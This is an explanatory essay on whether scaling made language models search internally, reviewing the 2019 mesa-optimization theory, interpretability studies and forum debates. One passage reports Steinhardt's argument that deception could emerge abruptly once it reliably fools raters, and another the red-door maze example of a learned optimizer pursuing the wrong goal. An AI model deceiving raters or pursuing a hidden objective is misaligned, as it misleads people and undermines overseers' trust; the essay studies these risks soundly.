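# Did larger language models learn to search internally? The 2019 prediction and the evidence since

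## What internal search would be in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. Because nobody writes the rules the network uses to make predictions, researchers have to work them out by examining the trained network.

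In June 2019, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training can produce a network that is itself an optimizer, one that searches internally for outputs that score well on an objective of its own. They thought this was more likely in models with more capacity. Language models have grown enormously since then. To judge whether they learned to search, we need some idea of what a search would consist of inside a model whose only output is a prediction of the next piece of text.

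### The forward pass

A model works on tokens, which are words, word fragments and special characters. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, which the network's layers revise one after another. Each layer has two main components: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP, or feed-forward layer), which processes information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software around the network then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A single run, from text to next-token prediction, is called a forward pass, and the numbers computed inside the network during that run are called activations.

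In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, information moves only upward through the layers during a pass. A layer can read what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, but it cannot send its result back down for another round. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can happen in sequence, regardless of how many run in parallel. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit as the length of the longest chain of simple operations in which each must wait for the one before. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculated an upper bound of 11,662 operations at the longest input. These are elementary operations such as additions, and summing a thousand numbers in pairs takes ten of them in a row. The bound is the same for easy and hard questions of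 the same length.

A model can get around this limit by writing. Each new token goes back into the first layer, so a model that writes *T* tokens puts its information through *T* forward passes in sequence (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026). *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of written steps enlarges the set of problems a transformer can decide. A model can search in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, by trying one option and then another. Internal search would instead have to happen in the activations, between one token and the next.

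Search may be hard to fit into a single forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain problems, including planning in Markov decision processes (a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty). They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in one pass. NicholasKees and janus (2022) note in *Searching for Search* that a search algorithm typically calls the same routine many times, such as the one that judges how good a position is. A transformer layer cannot run twice in one pass, so training would have to build a separate copy of the routine in every layer that needs it. Neither argument rules out a short search that quickly compares a few candidates.

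### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A chess program that lists moves, predicts where each leads, scores the results and plays the best one fits this definition. A printed book of good openings does not, even though a player who follows it may make the same moves.

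The definition concerns internal structure, so behaviour alone is not enough to tell whether a system meets it. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but runs no algorithm for doing so. Its designer did the searching, by going through possible tools until one worked. Most image classifiers are like the cap because they don't optimize anything themselves, even though training optimized them to make few errors.

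Training is a search too, through possible settings of the parameters, and the paper calls the training algorithm the *base optimizer*. If the trained network is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer*, which means a learned optimizer. The distinction matters because the two optimizers can have different objectives. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

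In a footnote, the paper acknowledges that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent, goal-directed behaviour that worries its authors. The definition of search is also loose. The forum post *clarifying mesa optimization* notes that an attention layer scans many inputs and reweights them, which might technically qualify. Every language model also ends its pass by scoring all the tokens in its vocabulary, and the software then picks a high-scoring one. If that were enough, every language model would be an optimizer and the 2019 prediction would be trivial. But those scores are the output of the pass, and the question is whether the network set up candidates and measured them against some criterion while computing the scores.

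*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a study of a network trained on a puzzle game, gives a more usable criterion. It defines search as generating several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. A language model that searches in this sense would have, inside the network, more than one candidate, an evaluation of the candidates, and a choice that depends on the evaluation. A learned rule that maps input features to an output without comparing candidates is a heuristic.

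Heuristics can show signs of search without performing any. *clarifying mesa optimization* gives the example of a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to work through variations and relies on pattern recognition shaped by years of slow calculation. The post's guess was that neural networks would mostly work this way, using stacks of heuristics that approximate pieces of an optimization procedure. *Searching for Searching for Search* goes further, claiming that a network with a limited number of steps can only approximate an open-ended search with a series of heuristics, which blurs the line between the two. The line probably is blurred, but it still matters whether the activations contain rival candidates at all, and experiments can address that question.

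### Lookup, composition, lookahead, search

Much of the evidence about language models concerns computation somewhere between recalling a fact and running a search. The four kinds of computation below are a convenient way to organize the evidence and don't come from any single paper.

*Lookup* means retrieving a stored association, such as producing "Austin" after "The capital of Texas is". Much of this retrieval appears to happen in the feed-forward layers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) summarizes research that treats these layers as memories in which a key retrieves a value, with room for roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model with more parameters can therefore look up more, regardless of its other abilities.

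*Composition* feeds the result of one lookup into another. "Austin" also completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but the prompt never mentions Texas. Lindsey and colleagues traced this prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and found activity that represents Texas on the way to the answer. When they replaced that activity with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

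In *lookahead*, a word that the model has not yet written influences the words before it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" naturally continues with "an accountant", and the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the noun that follows. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), who give this example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the term "latent planning" only when an internal representation of the later word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the text leading up to it. They contrast this with "The capital of Texas is Austin", where a representation of Austin may well be active early and cause the final word, but "is" would have come next anyway.

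Search means comparing candidates and choosing among them. Suppose a model has to write a line that rhymes with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and could end it with either "rabbit" or "habit". A model that searches would represent both words, score each by how well it could end a sensible line about a carrot, and write the line to end with the higher-scoring word. Lindsey and colleagues found activity for both words in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it began the second line. This is evidence that the model represented the candidates, but showing that it scored them and chose between them would take separate evidence.

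Success at one of these does not establish the next, because in each case something simpler could produce the same result. A model might answer the Dallas question from a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues found such a shortcut running alongside the two-step route. Even real composition follows a single chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin, without considering any other state. Lookahead doesn't require comparing alternatives either. "Handles financial records" may retrieve "accountant" by association, and "accountant" then promotes "an". A bookkeeper also handles financial records, but takes "a". The network would be searching if it represented both nouns, rated them and wrote "an" because "accountant" rated higher. Its output would look the same if it had simply looked up "accountant" without representing any other noun.

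### Probes and causal interventions

Researchers mainly use two methods to look inside a network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property off the activations, such as the word that will end the line. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation reads. In a causal intervention, researchers change an activation and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. The common form is activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) applied both methods to an image model that counts objects. In the last layers, probes read the count from the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions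 had no effect. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but patching changed the answer. Language models also show a gap between what probes can decode and what the model uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in three model families, but only one of the models they tested relied on it there.

Interventions have weaknesses too. Patching can show that a position affects the output, but not what information it carries, and NicholasKees and janus worry that editing one concept will disturb many others entangled with it. Lindsey and colleagues, whose method is among the most detailed, report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present only the successes. Failing to find search is therefore weak evidence that it is absent, especially since a network might compare candidates in a compressed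 form that nobody thought to look for.

The Sokoban network is the best worked example of why finding a plan inside a network doesn't show that the network searches. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the network's activations, which way the boxes and the player would move. The box probe was accurate (86 out of 100 on F1, a standard score), and edits based on it redirected the network in 49% of cases on average. The player probe scored 72, and edits based on it worked in only 7%. So the network had a plan for the boxes, which the box probe could read up to 50 moves ahead, and the plan drove its behaviour. But the team found no representation of how good a plan was, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

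A year later, much the same group worked out the mechanism from the network's weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe path segments that grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a segment runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that an alternative can emerge. Where segments conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the others. This is much closer to generating candidates, evaluating them and choosing one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied the same type of network and counts an agent as planning only if it evaluates different possible plans. It also reports that the agent dropped routes that turned out to be infeasible.

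This network has 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than even a small language model has. It is also recurrent, so it runs its three layers three times before every move and carries its internal state over to the next move. Something like search evidently does not require a large network, at least in a narrow game and when the network can repeat its own steps.

### Scale and depth

"Scale" can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or training compute, which is the total arithmetic done in training and grows roughly with the product of the other two. Depth, the number of layers, is a separate design choice. Meta's Llama 3 405B has almost six times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B but 126 layers compared with 80, according to *LIMINAL* (2025). The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters and only 61 layers. It is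 a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks, or experts, so only 33 billion parameters are active at a time. Li found that total parameters are a better predictor than active parameters of how many facts such models recall, so adding experts improves lookup without adding layers.

Layer counts are becoming a less reliable guide to how many sequential steps a model can perform. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has 93 layers, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of them carry a running state from token to token. In a network like this, the number of layers may not limit the number of sequential steps the way it does in a standard transformer.

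Outsiders mostly do not know the parameter counts of the best-known commercial models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes size. Li's method estimates size from how many obscure facts a model can recall, with a margin of error of about a factor of three in either direction. Successive generations also differ in data, architecture and training recipe. Li cites the finding that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard benchmarks. Size therefore may or may not be the reason a new model can do something its predecessor could not.

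Comparisons between model sizes are cleaner within a single family, which is why Hanna and Ameisen worked with one, Alibaba's Qwen-3. Even within a family, larger models can also be deeper. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number of parameters grows about 27-fold, and the bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for sequential operations rises from 4,490 to 11,662.

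## Why the 2019 theory expected size to matter

The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues ties learned optimizers to *model capacity*, meaning how extensive a set of algorithms training can find in a given model, rather than to parameter count. Adding parameters is one way to enlarge that set, but probably not the most effective one. Some of the paper's other arguments about size suggest that it makes learned optimizers less likely, so the prediction about larger models is more conditional than a one-line summary implies.

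### Capacity and reachability

Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, changes the parameters in small steps that each tend to reduce the error. If every small change to the current network makes it worse, training may never reach a much better algorithm that is many changes away. Hubinger and colleagues therefore ask how *reachable* a learned optimizer is, meaning whether a path of mostly improving networks leads to it. Search is a hard case because much of the algorithm may have to be in place before any of it helps. For example, a routine that generates candidate moves is useless until another routine can evaluate them.

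Capacity matters because a broader space of algorithms is more likely to include an optimizer that training can find. But the paper adds the condition "assuming the base optimizer is incentivized to do so". The base optimizer is the training process, so searching has to improve the training score more than the alternatives would. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet this condition because a few fixed rules give perfect play, so training would reward search no more in a trillion-parameter network than in a tiny one.

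The paper's examples of high capacity are recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at the next step, and neural Turing machines, which have a separate memory to write to and read from. Neither has to be large, but both allow a wider range of computations, such as looping and storing intermediate results. At the other extreme, a table that stores the correct output for every input will never be an optimizer, however large it grows.

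In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger suggested a more direct link to the number of parameters, based on the lottery ticket hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a large network contains many sub-networks before training, a few of them happen to be near a good solution, and training amplifies those. The number of possible sub-networks grows very rapidly with the size of the network, so a big enough network might contain the beginnings of a search by chance, which would ease the reachability problem. Hubinger offered this as a possibility and said that researchers do not understand well enough what training favours.

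### When searching pays

Search helps most when situations vary a lot. Training has to find rules that work in every situation the model may encounter, whereas search only has to find a good action for the current situation, even if it never came up in training. Chess, Go and shogi branch so widely that the best programs of the time relied on hand-written tree search guided by learned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues thought that an ordinary network without hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well.

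Search can also be a compact way to store a complicated policy (a rule for what to do in each situation). For example, a general procedure for solving mazes takes much less space to write down than turn-by-turn directions through a long maze. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so the paper argues that a model might learn the general procedure even if it only ever saw one maze.

Another of the paper's arguments is relevant to language models, although the paper doesn't apply it to them. People often weigh options, so a system that predicts people may need some machinery for reasoning about optimization, which it could reuse for its own outputs. The paper extends this argument to tasks with human-generated training data, a category that includes most text. But the argument is weak. In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the version that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues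 posted on the AI Alignment Forum, one reader pointed out that a system can reason about photosynthesis without being able to photosynthesize. The reader allowed that optimization might be a special case because it is so general. Another participant, who defended a version of the argument, still called it "pretty speculative".

### The trade-off as a formula

Hubinger and colleagues turn the point about varied situations into a small mathematical model. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of options still in play. Choosing between "rabbit" and "habit" as the end of a line would take one bit, and choosing one word out of 256 would take eight. The model has four quantities:

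- *N* is the number of different situations, each of which requires a completely distinct policy.
- *P* is the total optimization that training applies, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- *x* is the optimization that the trained network performs itself, each time it faces a situation.
- *f*(*x*) is the share of *P* that training must spend to produce a network capable of *x* bits of search.

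Training can spend what remains, *P* − *f*(*x*), on tuning heuristics, but it has to spread that remainder over all *N* situations. The network's own search needs no such spreading, because all of it goes into whichever situation comes up. The best amount of search, written x*, is then:

```
x* = argmax over x of  (P − f(x)) / N + x      subject to f(x) ≤ P
```

"Argmax" means the value of *x* that makes the expression largest. Unless that value is at the edge of the range *x* can take, it is the point where one more bit of search would require exactly *N* more bits from training. Using those *N* bits on heuristics instead would also give every situation one more bit.

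The paper does not specify *f*, so this example assumes *f*(*x*) = *x*², which means each further bit of search takes more optimization to produce than the last. It also assumes *P* = 10,000. The numbers are only illustrative. The table's totals are bits of optimization per situation, from heuristics and search together.

| Situations (*N*) | Total without search | Best *x* | Total at best *x* | Best *x* if capped at 8 | Total with the cap |
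|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 | 8 | 107.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 8 | 17.9 |

With ten situations, training can produce so many heuristics for each that search adds almost nothing. With a thousand, heuristics alone provide 10 bits per situation and search provides 100. The best *x* in the last row would be 500 without the limit on training, but an *x* of 100 already uses all 10,000 bits (100²).

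The cap of 8 represents a shallow forward pass, which can perform only a few steps in sequence. The paper notes in a footnote that some maximum must exist because a trained network has limited computation. Its condition is that the capacity to search matters only to the extent that the task rewards searching. For ten situations, the cap makes no difference, so raising it would not make the network search more. For a thousand situations, the cap removes over four-fifths of the total, and raising it by one bit would recover almost one bit.

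The formula does not include the number of parameters. Size affects the result mainly by raising the cap, if the larger network is also deeper, and by lowering *f*, if training finds a search more easily in a larger network. Suppose a larger network halved *f*(*x*) to *x*²/2. The best *x* for ten situations would double to 10, which is above the cap of 8, so the cap would limit *x* there too. Longer training raises *P*, but in the first two rows the best *x* stays the same and all the extra optimization goes into heuristics. More varied training data may raise *N*. Developers who scale up a language model usually change several of these at once.

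A commenter on the forum version disputed one of the model's assumptions, stated in a footnote, that how hard it is to find a search of a given strength does not depend on the environment. The commenter called this "blatantly false", since a practical search has to build in knowledge of its domain. For example, finding the longest path through a network of links is hard in general but easy if the links run one way and never form a loop. One author replied that environments differ mainly in how much search they need rather than in how hard it is to obtain, but agreed to soften the wording. The published footnote says only that the difficulty should be "relatively independent" of the environment. The commenter still had the opposite intuition.

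The other objection matters more for language models. The formula assigns a separate policy to each situation, but a commenter on Hubinger and colleagues' post observed that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, did well on many tasks with the single policy of predicting text. If tasks share most of their structure, *N* is much smaller than the number of tasks. In the example, a thousand tasks would call for an *x* of 100 if they were unrelated, but only 5 if they came down to ten distinct policies. The amount of search the theory predicts in a language model therefore depends heavily on how much of language one set of rules can cover, and nobody has a measure of that.

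### Time, memory and depth

A search takes up little storage but needs time to run. On AXRP, Hubinger contrasted it with a lookup table that gives the same answers, which is enormous but fast because the answers were computed beforehand. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) concludes that pressure to keep the network's description short favours learned optimizers, while pressure to compute quickly favours heuristics prepared during training. It also offers a conjecture, labelled speculative, that neither the shallowest nor the smallest logic circuit that solves a given problem can be an optimizer.

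A network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can compute in sequence. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked Hubinger whether favoring shallow networks would work against search, and Hubinger agreed that it would. A wide, shallow network can do many things in parallel, but a search needs successive steps to generate and refine possibilities. By this reasoning, two networks with the same number of parameters could have quite different chances of learning to search, and extra depth would improve those chances more than extra width.

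Memory relaxes the time limit, because a network that can save intermediate results and return to them doesn't have to finish the whole computation before it produces an output. Hubinger and colleagues call this *statefulness* and argue that it favours optimizers. They also count it as an increase in capacity, so a small recurrent network may have more of the relevant kind of capacity than a far larger network that processes each input once. The small recurrent network that learned Sokoban fits this well.

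A forum post from August 2022, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, weighs the time search takes against its simplicity. It concedes that training could favor search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. A network that searches needs little or no extra computation there, so the simplicity of search could be the deciding factor. Ordinary text is full of regularities, so on this view heuristics would be more likely to be favored for most of what a language model does.

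### Does extra room remove the pressure to compress?

Taken alone, the compression argument implies that learned optimizers should become less common as models grow, the opposite of what the argument from a larger space of algorithms implies. Hubinger and colleagues write that a network's size puts a hard limit on how complicated a function it can represent. Training for the best performance within that limit favours compact policies such as search. A larger network has room to store a great many heuristics instead, so the pressure towards compact policies is weaker.

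Hubinger addressed the problem in a December 2019 post, *Inductive biases stick around*, using a phenomenon called double descent. As a network gets larger, its error on new data can fall, then rise around the point where the network is just big enough to fit its training data perfectly, and then fall again. Beyond that point, all the networks fit the training data equally well, so a better fit can't explain why the larger ones do better on new data. Hubinger inferred that larger networks find simpler solutions, even though they have more parameters. If so, larger models would still favour compact policies, and therefore optimizers.

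The replies were sceptical. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found it more plausible that something strange was happening in double descent than that larger models are simpler. Shah also expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit their data perfectly, in which case the effect would not apply. Shah did not think this undermined the case for learned optimizers, because humans are in the same position and should count as optimizers. Another reader, samsamoa, noted that double descent disappears if developers stop training once performance on held-out data stops improving.

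John Maxwell objected to the use of the word "simple", arguing that training may favour smooth functions, whose output changes gradually with the input, and that a smooth function does not necessarily have a short description. Even if learned optimizers and the networks that training finds are both compressible, those networks may not be learned optimizers.

These objections seem strong for language models, which do not come close to predicting their training text perfectly. Hubinger had restricted the claim to models with zero training error, and acknowledged on AXRP that developers generally don't train that far. He was nonetheless firmer about scale in that interview than in the paper. In 2019 he and his coauthors thought that spending far more computation on training a model than on running it generally favoured heuristics. In 2021 he expected more computation at either stage to make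 learned optimizers more likely, because search needs computation at run time and a longer training process has more chance to settle on a simple solution.

### What the forum comments disputed

In the forum version of the argument, Hubinger and colleagues used the term *algorithmic range* for what the paper calls model capacity. A commenter could not see how this differed from the size of the set of functions a model can express, or from *inductive bias*, the tendency of a training setup to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The commenter would have called the loops of a recurrent network an inductive bias. The post made the distinction less clear by listing the limit that size imposes as a kind of simplicity bias. The commenter also pointed out that lookup tables have high capacity in the usual sense but a low algorithmic range.

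The reply was that the two terms mean "basically the same thing", except that the authors cared more about which general procedures a model can learn than about how many layers it has. They changed the paper's wording to "model capacity" to avoid confusing machine learning researchers, and the paper now discusses the size limit under that heading. The new term is more familiar but loses a useful distinction. As the lookup table shows, a model can gain capacity in the ordinary sense without becoming any more likely to search.

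In a comment on *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), the next post in the series, Shah treated algorithmic range, simplicity bias and time penalties as examples of one pattern. All three affect whether training settles on heuristics and rough proxies or on the best solution to the task. This reading of the paper is reasonable, but it leaves no separate quantity called capacity that an experimenter could vary while holding the rest fixed.

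Under the forum post, a commenter and one of the authors discussed whether a bigger network would need to search at all. Their main example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. The commenter expected the network to play very well without the tree search, and to keep improving if DeepMind made it larger. The commenter thought a very large bundle of learned heuristics could play good chess with enough capacity and training. The author believed that AlphaZero without its tree search played at about the level of an International Master, which is strong but not superhuman. The author suspected that the network already did some searching internally and would have to do more to match the full program.

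The commenter then predicted the opposite effect of size. Even if the current network did run something like a tree search, a larger one with the same training probably would not. Both sides could cite the network's good play without external search, and nobody in the thread had looked inside the network.

Another participant described a game that can't be played well with heuristics. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and a cryptographic function scrambles the string after each turn. Player 1 wins if the string, written in binary, begins with a 1 after ten turns. The scrambling leaves no pattern to learn, so the only way to find a good move is to compute where the possible moves lead. The commenter accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of that word. Most text is nothing like this game, though the solution to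 a hard puzzle or the proof of a theorem may come closer.

The paper's claim that search generalizes well also drew an objection. Search works in new situations only if the system can tell what its options are, what each would lead to and how good the results would be. AlphaZero has the exact rules of its games, but a learned optimizer would have to learn a model of the consequences. Searching with a bad model may well be worse than following a good rule of thumb.

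### What the paper did not predict

The paper gives no number of parameters, depth or amount of training at which search should appear. It gives no date either, though Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers to occur mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They described the conditions that produce learned optimizers as "very poorly understood". They offered theoretical considerations instead of examples, partly because the limited tools for examining networks and the lack of a precise definition of "optimizer" made it hard to tell whether any given model was one.

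The paper also didn't make a forecast about language models. It concentrates on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. It also singles out generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and a second tries to distinguish it from real data. A commenter on the Hubinger and colleagues post noticed that it didn't discuss supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce known answers, and suggested adding a note that a predictor could also become an optimizer if its training data were diverse enough. Language models are first trained as predictors in this way, with the next token of an existing text as the known answer. The paper does allow, in a footnote, that optimization might arise in any sufficiently expressive learned system.

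When Filan asked in 2021 how often trained networks are learned optimizers, Hubinger answered "I have no idea" but guessed that most were not. He thought even OpenAI Five, which had played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, probably relied on many heuristics and little search.

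## Three views of what scale produced

Since 2020, researchers have offered several accounts of what scaling up does to a language model. One is that larger models learn to search internally. Another is that they learn better and better heuristics, which leave little for search to add. A third is that the number of steps a model can take in sequence matters more than its number of parameters, so search should appear in written reasoning or in recurrent networks before it appears in a single forward pass. The accounts overlap, and most people who argued for one allowed for a mixture.

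### Scale brings search

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, made a general argument for the search view in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023). It rests on two principles for predicting what future models can do. The first is that if a capability would lower the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, later models will probably acquire it, even if current ones show little sign of it. Loss falls predictably as models get larger and train on more data, so they must keep learning things that help with prediction. Arithmetic helps, for example, because some of the training text contains sums.

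The other principle is that complex heuristics replace simple ones as models and datasets grow. Steinhardt's main example is chain of thought. Writing out intermediate reasoning made small models less accurate, because their reasoning was confused, and helped only very large ones. People made that switch by prompting the models differently, but a network can also switch internally when a new feature starts to predict better than the one it had relied on.

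Planning fits both principles. A model that could simulate the plans of writers and their characters would predict text better, much as the 2019 paper argued about predicting people. Planning is also complex, because several steps have to go right before it is useful, so it should help only fairly capable models. Steinhardt thought that Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer programs, might already plan. A program that returns a running total has to create a variable for the total near the beginning, and Codex often called this variable "sum". This suggests planning, but a model that had seen thousands of such programs could do the same by repeating a common pattern.

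Later stages of training may push further in this direction. Reinforcement learning on whole answers extends the training objective from one token to one round of conversation. Developers also select chains of thought that reached the right answer and train models to predict each next token in them. Steinhardt compares this with AlphaZero, whose network learned to predict the results of a tree search and so came to represent long-term plans implicitly.

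If Steinhardt is right, the change could be abrupt. The essay uses deception as an example. Suppose human raters give a good honest answer 6 points out of 7, and a deceptive answer 6.5 if they miss the deception and 1 if they catch it. Deception then scores higher on average only if it succeeds more than 91% of the time, so a model might hardly ever attempt it until it was very good at it. Unreliable search could likewise score worse than a quick rule, and its absence from small models would then be weak evidence about whether large ones search.

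Steinhardt's essay defines optimization as considering a large and varied set of possible policies for reaching a goal, wherever that happens, and does not claim that large models will search within one forward pass. As evidence of planning, it cites chain-of-thought prompting and an experiment in which Codex simulated a planning algorithm in its output, both of which involve many passes. In a footnote, Steinhardt concedes that the loss may stop falling, that other capabilities may be enough to lower it, and that a transformer's depth limits what it can compute. He also expects models trained only to predict text to plan less than models trained by reinforcement learning.

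In *Selection vs Control*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski separates two processes that people call optimization. A selection process can produce candidates and evaluate each one. A control process, such as a thermostat, acts on its surroundings without trying out the alternatives first. The 2019 definition of an optimizer covers only selection. Demski thought both concepts were meaningful and did not want to reserve the word "optimization" for either.

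In 2020, Demski applied the distinction to GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model. GPT-3 got better at many tasks when its prompt contained a few worked examples, without any change to its parameters, an ability called in-context learning. When agents trained by reinforcement learning kept improving after training had stopped, people took it as a sign of an optimizer inside the network, and Demski saw no reason to treat a text predictor differently.

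Demski used the weather to show how prediction can come to require learning. If rain always lasts two days, a model only has to memorize that, but if the pattern keeps changing, the model has to work out the current pattern from recent days to predict well. With enough variety, a general procedure for adapting may be easier to learn than all the separate patterns.

GPT-3 might not have reached that stage, and may instead have been using the examples to recognize a task it already knew. Demski was unsure which description was right. But the boundary between them seemed fuzzy, so Demski expected further scaling to move models across it, towards being powerful learners and hence optimizers. This claim is weaker than saying that scale produces search, and Demski accepted that such learners might not count as optimizers under a definition that requires search. After discussion, Demski downgraded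 the evidence for learned optimizers in existing systems from significant to small.

### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

A line of experiments on small transformers gives the search view its most exact example of a learned optimizer. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues asked what a network does when its prompt contains pairs of numbers and it has to infer the rule that connects them. Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the number 3. The rule is to double the input, so the answer is 6. A program could find the rule by gradient descent. It would start with a multiplier *w* of zero, measure the squared error on the examples, and adjust *w* in small steps to reduce that error:

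```
error to reduce:                  L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²
prediction for x after one step:  η Σ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x)
```

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the example inputs and outputs, and η sets the size of the step. A simplified attention layer can compute the second line by comparing the new input with each earlier input and adding up the earlier outputs, weighted by how well the inputs match. Each layer performs one step of the optimization. With η at 0.1, the first layer predicts 3. A second layer repeats the procedure on the remaining error and raises the prediction to 4.5, and a third raises it to 5.25.

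To test whether training would produce this behavior, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single simplified attention layer on random problems of this type, mostly with ten examples of ten input numbers each. On 10,000 new problems, the layer's predictions nearly matched those of one step of gradient descent. Its weights matched those the researchers had worked out by hand, apart from a difference in scale. The layer and the algorithm also went wrong in the same way on inputs larger than those used in training. Networks with more layers did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer, because they had also learned to transform the inputs in a way that speeds up the descent.

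Those problems directly rewarded learning from examples. A follow-up paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, instead used next-element prediction, as in language models. Each training sequence was a list of numbers with its own randomly drawn rule, which determined each step from the one before. Memorizing one sequence's rule therefore didn't help with the next sequence.

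The early layers of the trained networks paired each element with its predecessor, in effect turning the prompt into a set of worked examples. Later layers fitted a rule to those examples. As the sequence grew longer, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell almost exactly as they would after three and seven steps, respectively, of an optimization algorithm that the researchers had derived mathematically. Probes could also predict the next element more accurately from later layers, as expected if each layer improves the fit.

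These results show that training on prediction alone can produce a network that optimizes something while it runs. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their networks as a toy model of what the 2019 paper described, and say the phenomenon needs more study outside their controlled setting. The exact match with gradient descent also depends on the data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer model of this kind learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the training data's distribution meets a certain condition. It also proves that, in general, the trained model does not perform ordinary gradient descent.

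It is debatable whether this counts as search. The network revises a single rule from layer to layer rather than comparing several and choosing the best. Steinhardt contrasts strong optimization with local hill-climbing, and gradient descent is local hill-climbing. NicholasKees and janus list gradient descent, along with natural selection, among the processes that people disagree about. The objective is also only to fit the numbers in the prompt, and involves no plan for achieving anything in the world.

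A single attention layer already had an optimizer, so the experiments did not show one appearing as a network grew. Adding layers helped because each one performed another optimization step. The best network in the 2023 comparison had relatively few parameters and two attention layers, one of them purpose-built to solve the whole fitting problem at once. It predicted better than ordinary transformers with seven layers. The experiments matter for the search view because they show that ordinary training can find an optimizer. The 2019 paper had listed the difficulty of finding one as a serious obstacle. It remains unknown whether training is more likely to find one in a bigger network.

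### Scale brings better heuristics

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, drew the distinction that best expresses the heuristics view. *Direct optimization* searches for the best-scoring answer to each problem as it arises, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves before each turn. *Amortised optimization* learns a function from many examples of problems and good solutions, then applies the function to new problems. It is called amortised because the large amount of computation used in training is spread over many later answers, each of which takes little computation to produce.

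Several readers found the mathematics in the original post confusing, and one proposed a simpler version. With small changes, it looks like this:

```
direct:     answer(x) = the y that minimizes L(x, y)
amortised:  answer(x) = f(x; φ*)
            φ* = the parameters φ that minimize the average of D(y, f(x; φ))
                 over the training examples (x, y)
```

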